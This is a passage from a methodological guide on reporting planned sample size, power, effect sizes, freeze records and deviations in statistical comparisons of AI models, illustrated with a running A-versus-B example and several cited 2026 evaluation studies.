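The interval, which runs from −0.014 to 0.033, is more informative. It suggests that rewriting the notes probably improves factual agreement by no more than about 3 points on a 100-point scale. If that is too little to justify the extra processing, the pilot was large enough to be useful. Vadnere and Lonarkar had declared no margin, so they can't claim equivalence, but they offer a second explanation, that ambiguous notes may not be the main reason models disagree. None of their six comparisons survived correction for multiple testing, including one with an uncorrected p-value of 0.010, and they called the results exploratory.

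## What should a report say about planned sample size and power?

Suppose the evaluators report only that B scored 1.5 points higher than A, with a p-value of 0.16. Readers can't tell whether the evaluators planned to use 1,050 questions or stopped there because the money ran out. They also can't tell whether that many questions could have detected a gap that matters to the buyers. The evaluators know both answers and can give them in a paragraph.

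A report should give the sample size and power stated in the plan, without recalculating them from the observed gap. The verdict should come from the frozen decision rule alone, whatever the power was.

### What readers need

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The decision and its smallest effect of interest | Judge whether the evaluators aimed at a gap that matters, and compare it with the confidence interval |
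| The assumed variance and its source (for A and B, the discordance rate) | Check the assumption against the data |
| Alpha, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided | Know how often the rule names a false winner |
| Target power | Know how often the design misses the smallest effect of interest |
| Planned sample size | Recalculate it from the items above |
| Realised sample size, and the reason for any difference | Judge whether the results could have influenced when the evaluators stopped |
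| Date of freezing, and where the record is | Check that the rule came before the results |
| Every deviation, and what the evaluators had seen when they made it | Judge whether the results could have influenced the change |

The sample-size formula links the first five items, so readers can work out any one of them from the other four, but not from only three. For example, "1,050 questions, 80% power, alpha 0.05" could mean a test for a 2.4-point gap if the models disagree on 8% of questions, or a 3.9-point gap if they disagree on 20%.

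### A specimen paragraph

Suppose the evaluators took their discordance rate from earlier versions of the two models. They could then write:

> We wanted to know whether B answers questions of this kind more accurately than A, by enough to justify its higher price. Buyers would pay for a gain of at least 3 percentage points, so we chose a sample size to detect that gap. We assumed that the models would disagree on 12% of questions, the rate we found for their previous versions on 2,000 similar questions. With a two-sided alpha of 0.05, 1,050 questions gave an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap (58% if the models disagreed on 20% of questions). We registered this plan publicly on 1 September 2026, before either model had answered a question. We followed the plan, and both models answered all 1,050 questions and disagreed on 12% of them. B scored 1.5 points higher (95% confidence interval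 −0.6 to 3.6, p = 0.16). Under the registered rule, the test has not shown a difference. The interval includes both zero and 3 points, so the test has not shown that the models are equally accurate either.

The evaluators could have written everything up to the registration date before the evaluation, and it would read the same if B had won.

If the grading fault described earlier had removed 150 questions, the report would give both the planned power of 80% and the recalculated power of 74%, and the verdict would not change.

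### The same result, badly reported

The left column below is a faulty version of the paragraph, one sentence per row.

| Faulty sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "We fixed our analysis in advance and tested about 1,000 questions." | Gives no date and no record to check, and hides whether the sample matched the plan. |
| "The evaluation had 80% power." | Omits the gap and alpha. Power was 80% for a 3-point gap but 29% for a 1.5-point gap. |
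| "Our smallest effect of interest was 1.5 points." | Takes the figure from the result. The buyers' figure was 3 points. |
| "B narrowly missed significance (p = 0.16)." | Leaves out the interval, and adds a category, the narrow miss, that the frozen rule doesn't contain. |
| "Observed power was only 29%, so the test was too small to detect the improvement." | Restates the p-value, and assumes the improvement that the test failed to show. |
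| "With 4,200 questions, the difference would be significant." | Treats the observed gap as the true one. Even if it were, a test of that size would miss it 20% of the time. |
| "We therefore recommend B as the more accurate model." | Replaces the registered verdict. If the evaluators prefer B for other reasons, they should list those separately. |

Most of the numbers are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the problems.

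### Explaining the effect size and the variance

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a warning about political bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. In their survey experiment, 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT. The strongest warning, that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party, cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

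In the supplement, DiGiuseppe and Robison explain that they wanted 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect in their pilot. They admit to having no scientific justification for this number and say they chose it because a chatbot that lost a quarter of its influence would still be very persuasive. Readers may find that reason weak, but they can dispute it because they know what it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison add that, with the study complete, the minimum detectable effect is "an ex ante design target rather than an ex post summary of statistical power".

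Their variance assumption was less accurate. The simulation assumed that other information about the participants, such as their initial opinions, would explain 50% of the variation in the outcome. In the main analysis, the whole model explained about 16%. The resulting standard error of 0.056 gives about 76% power for an effect of 0.15, even though the sample was slightly larger than the 2,000 they had calculated they needed. The verdict still holds because the estimated effect of 0.22 was about four standard errors from zero. But anyone who reused the original assumption for a follow-up would plan for 500 people per group when 90% power would take nearly 800. Reporting the assumed and actual share of variation explained together would prevent this.

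Asjad's study of decompiled code reports both projected and actual minimum detectable effects. Based on the variation among the first five functions, the usual formula projected that 12 functions could detect effects of about 0.065 in one collection and 0.030 in the other. The actual minimum detectable effects at 12 functions were 0.133 and 0.039, because the added functions varied more. Asjad concludes that projections from a small pilot are optimistic "by construction". This is slightly too strong, because with normally distributed data, a pilot of five underestimates the variance about 59% of the time.

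Evaluators can also show in advance how power depends on the variance. For the study of human biases in language models, Jhang simulated power using the standard deviation from the development data, then 1.5 and 2 times that value. Each simulation assumed no effect, the smallest effect of interest or twice that effect, and applied the full decision procedure, including the correction for multiple tests. For A and B, the power to detect 3 points would fall from 80% to 46% if the standard deviation were 1.5 times as large as planned, and to 29% if it were twice as large.

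A report should also say whether the smallest effect of interest only sets the sample size or also affects the verdict. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how far language models revise a probability after reading a new sentence, and whether they revise it less if the sentence begins "Someone said that". Before the main runs, Jhang froze 5 points as the smallest effect of interest for such revisions. The test confirmed a smaller revision after hearsay in 13 of 15 model configurations, with differences from 2.0 to 8.9 points. The count of 13 therefore includes at least one difference that is statistically significant but smaller than the size Jhang had set as worth detecting.

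### When the study that ran is not the study that was planned

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of how post-training affects invented citations, tested fewer model versions than planned. The paper notes that the registered power figures described "a design that did not run", and it recalculates power for the smaller set using the same simulation and assumed effect. It does not report observed power because that would be circular. One main hypothesis failed, and the paper states that low power does not change the registered conclusion of "not supported".

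They then decided to collect data from three more versions on the original list. Before collecting it, they committed to stopping when the design reached the registered 80% power, without looking at the estimated effect, and to reporting the result either way. These commitments were careful, but they decided to add the data after a null result. If they would have left the set incomplete after a significant result, the new data are a second chance to reach significance, as another 1,050 questions would be for B. Readers can allow for this because the paper describes the order of events.

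*What Does a Harness Repair?* reports four studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits and other settings around a fixed language model. The researchers quote five planned-power figures and recalculate none of them from the results. One is the low figure mentioned earlier, for a verdict whose sample size they left unchanged. They also state that one group of hypotheses had no planned power, and that a comparison they had informally expected to be inconclusive gave a clear result.

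When two samples were smaller than they needed, they based the strength of their claims on the sample size rather than the results. In the third study, one set of forecasting questions was 23 items below the planned minimum, so they labelled its results exploratory and gave it no verdict. Before the fourth study, a pilot showed that the results of repeated searches for a good harness varied too much for five searches per condition to reach the precision they wanted. They ran five anyway and called their conclusions about the searches "indicative".

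### Listing deviations

Evaluators should list a deviation even if it seems harmless, because readers may judge it differently. For example, the fourth harness study's plan required the researchers to record, before the replication stage began, a hash of every request they would send to the models. They instead saved each request and its hash just before sending it, without committing the full lists in advance. They disclosed this change before the stage began and said it affected nothing else.

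After the results were in, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that under the study's plan, any departure from a registered procedure made every claim descriptive. The researchers accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

The penalty was too harsh for the fault, but waiving it after seeing five successes would have been the kind of revision that freezing is meant to prevent. A better plan would state in advance how a deviation affects the verdict, depending on whether the results could have influenced that deviation. For A and B, losing a setting because the provider withdrew it before the run would need only a note, but choosing a new threshold after the scores came in would leave the evaluators without a confirmatory result.

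*Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a convenient format in which each frozen file has a section of dated amendments, and each entry records whether the author had inspected results before making the change. Scoring settings also belong in the report. In the same paper, a different filter for extracting the final answer raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 23% to 57%, although the model's output was identical.

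### What a freeze record proves

A date in a report's text is only the evaluators' claim. Other records are stronger or weaker evidence depending on who controls them and when they become public.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published with the results | The released plan matches the file with that hash | When the evaluators wrote the plan |
| Hash published before the evaluation | This exact plan existed by that date | What the plan contains, until the evaluators release it |
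| Registration with an independent registry | The plan's contents and date | What the evaluators had already seen |

The first three harness studies are in the first row. Only a private repository records when the researchers froze those plans, but they released copies that anyone can check against the published hashes. They registered the fourth study's plan with the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026, and froze it in their own repository four minutes later. The registry therefore has an independent record of the time for that study.

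A private hash also can't show that there was only one plan. Someone could freeze ten rules, run the evaluation and publish the rule that gave the best result, with its genuine hash. If each rule had a 5% error rate and the results were independent, at least one rule would declare a false effect about 40% of the time. Rules applied to the same data usually give correlated results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

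Evaluators can close most of this gap with little effort by publishing the hash before they collect data, and the hash reveals nothing about the plan. Even a public registration can't prove that nobody had already looked at the results, so readers have to rely on the evaluators' logs or on data that did not exist at registration.

### An audit of equivalence claims

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* presents a summer 2026 audit of what developers report when they claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The audit found 17 such claims in research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation, but excluded one because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source, leaving 16.

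| What the source reported | Sources out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A margin stated in advance | 0 |
| A measured result, but no margin | 6 |
| Only words such as "negligible" | 10 |
| Enough information to check the sample size | 11 |
| Question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim | 0 |

Three sources released question-by-question results, but for other tasks. The author could not check the sample size of five sources. Some of these gave no sample size or no score for the original model, and some presented their main evidence only as an image of a chart.

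At a margin of 2 points, ten of the 11 claims the author could check met the paper's required sample size. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when 2,010 were required. But the formula behind these requirements gives only 60% power when the models are equally good. For 80% power, the GPTQ evaluation would need about 2,780 questions, and some of the other ten might also fall short. The requirements also rest on discordance rates from other comparisons, because none of the 16 sources reported its own.

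The audit shows that readers could not judge any of these claims by a standard its authors had set in advance. The audit's author does not call any of the claims false or treat the 16 sources as representative of the field.

The audit's own history shows why a margin must not come from the results. The first count found one claim below the required size. The author then reread the plan, which allowed a claim's own margin to be used if it had one, and took each source's largest reported loss as that margin. The count rose to five, then fell to four after another claim was excluded, and four remained the published figure for ten days. On 31 July 2026, the author withdrew this reading because a reported loss is an outcome, not a margin, and the count returned to one. The evaluators of A and B would make the same mistake if they declared 1.5 points their smallest effect of interest because B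 led by 1.5. The paper reports all four counts in order, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

### The five-line standard

The paper proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should:

1. declare a margin;
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. report the discordance rate beside the difference in scores;
4. give the sample size they used and the size they needed;
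5. release the result for every question.

The third line shows the changed answers that similar scores can hide. In the paper's main example, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. The fifth line lets other people check the rest. Anyone with the file can count the disagreements, rerun the test and apply a different margin. For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, the file is only a few megabytes.

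The example doesn't fully meet its own standard. It gives a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to 1.34 points, but no result for the equivalence test, which needs the 90% interval. The stated requirement of 2,730 questions comes from the formula that is too lenient, and 80% power would take about 3,780. Both figures are far above the example's 1,000 questions, so the conclusion that the evaluation was too small to support a claim of equivalence still holds.

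The paper argues that the standard suits any comparison between similar models, and most of it applies to A and B. For a test of difference, the smallest effect of interest replaces the margin and the frozen test replaces the equivalence test. The five lines omit alpha, the source of the assumed variance, the date of freezing and any deviations, although the paper reports these for its own work. Without the date and the deviations, a developer could choose the margin after seeing the scores and still appear to comply.

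### Official guidance

CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised medical trials, has long asked authors to explain how they determined the sample size.

For AI benchmarks, NIST argues in its summary of AI 800-3 that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Those assumptions include the variance, and an evaluator who follows the advice would have most of what a power calculation needs. But the summary does not mention planned power or sample size, so an evaluator could follow it and still leave readers unable to tell what size of gap the evaluation was designed to detect.

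A report should also state whether its claim covers only the benchmark's own questions or all similar questions, a distinction that Keller and colleagues draw and that evaluators easily forget to report. NIST notes that the difference between two models may be significant for the first kind of claim but not for the second. The phrase "questions of this kind" in the specimen paragraph makes the broader claim, and the interval from −0.6 to 3.6 points and the 80% power apply only to that claim.
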